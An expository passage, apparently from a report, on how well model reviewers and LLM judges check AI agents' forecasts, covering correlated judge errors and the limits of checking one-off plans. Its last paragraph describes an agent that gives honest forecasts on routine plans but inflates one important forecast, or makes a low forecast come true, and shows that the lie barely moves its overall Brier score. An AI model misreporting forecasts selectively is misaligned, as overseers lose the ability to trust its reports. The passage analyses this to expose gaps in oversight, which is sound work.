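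Agents solved 90.2% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 when Scout chose among their attempts, and 84.3% when the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified (78.0% with Scout and 75.8% with Gemini), perhaps because most of Scout's training came from command-line work. The developer would need to calibrate Scout's top score for an attempt against outcomes before using it as a forecast, because the optimizer's curse applies to it.

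Adding more reviewers helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts the number of judges n into an equivalent number of independent ones:

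n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Stronger models shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that each err on 8% of cases would both err on 0.64% of them. At 7.7 times that rate, both err on about 5%, so when one is wrong, the other usually is too.

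Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's own models were with each other. Combining leading models with small open ones gave more independent evidence, but the three strongest judges alone had the most accurate majority vote on the main test, since independence helps little if the extra judges are often wrong.

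Models can all agree and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. On about 5% of the items, every judge was wrong. These experiments used short questions with known answers, and models may share more or fewer errors when they review long plans. But the coding agents that agreed on a forecast before starting work were usually wrong.

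Looking for contradictions between a model's answers may not expose a shared error either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if the models' shared mistake is internally consistent, it produces no contradictions. Comparing reviews with known outcomes can reveal shared errors, but the developer still needs comparable cases to do this.

### Where the checks run out

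A single large plan may have no comparable cases. Suppose one reviewer gives a company's only database move a 90% chance of success and another gives it 40%. If the move fails, that is some evidence for the second reviewer, because failure was six times as likely under the second estimate (60%) as under the first (10%). But the evidence comes too late to help with the move. Roth and Tolbert's method for resolving such disagreements requires thousands of similar tasks.

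The company can check the parts of the plan that have happened many times before, such as making a backup or copying the records, but it then has to combine the results. If five stages each succeed 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 59% of the time when they fail independently, but 90% of the time when one underlying fault causes all the failures. The company can't tell from the separate success rates which case is closer to the truth. The new part of the plan may also be how the stages fit together, which nobody has tested.

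The checks also work poorly on an agent with a reason to misreport. An agent that carries out its own plan can make a low forecast come true, and one that wants approval may inflate a forecast only when the decision matters to it. For example, an agent might give honest forecasts for 999 routine plans and state 80% for one important plan whose true chance of success is 20%. The false forecast worsens its expected Brier score by 0.36 on that plan, but by only 0.00036 on average over all 1,000, which is too small a change to detect in its overall score.
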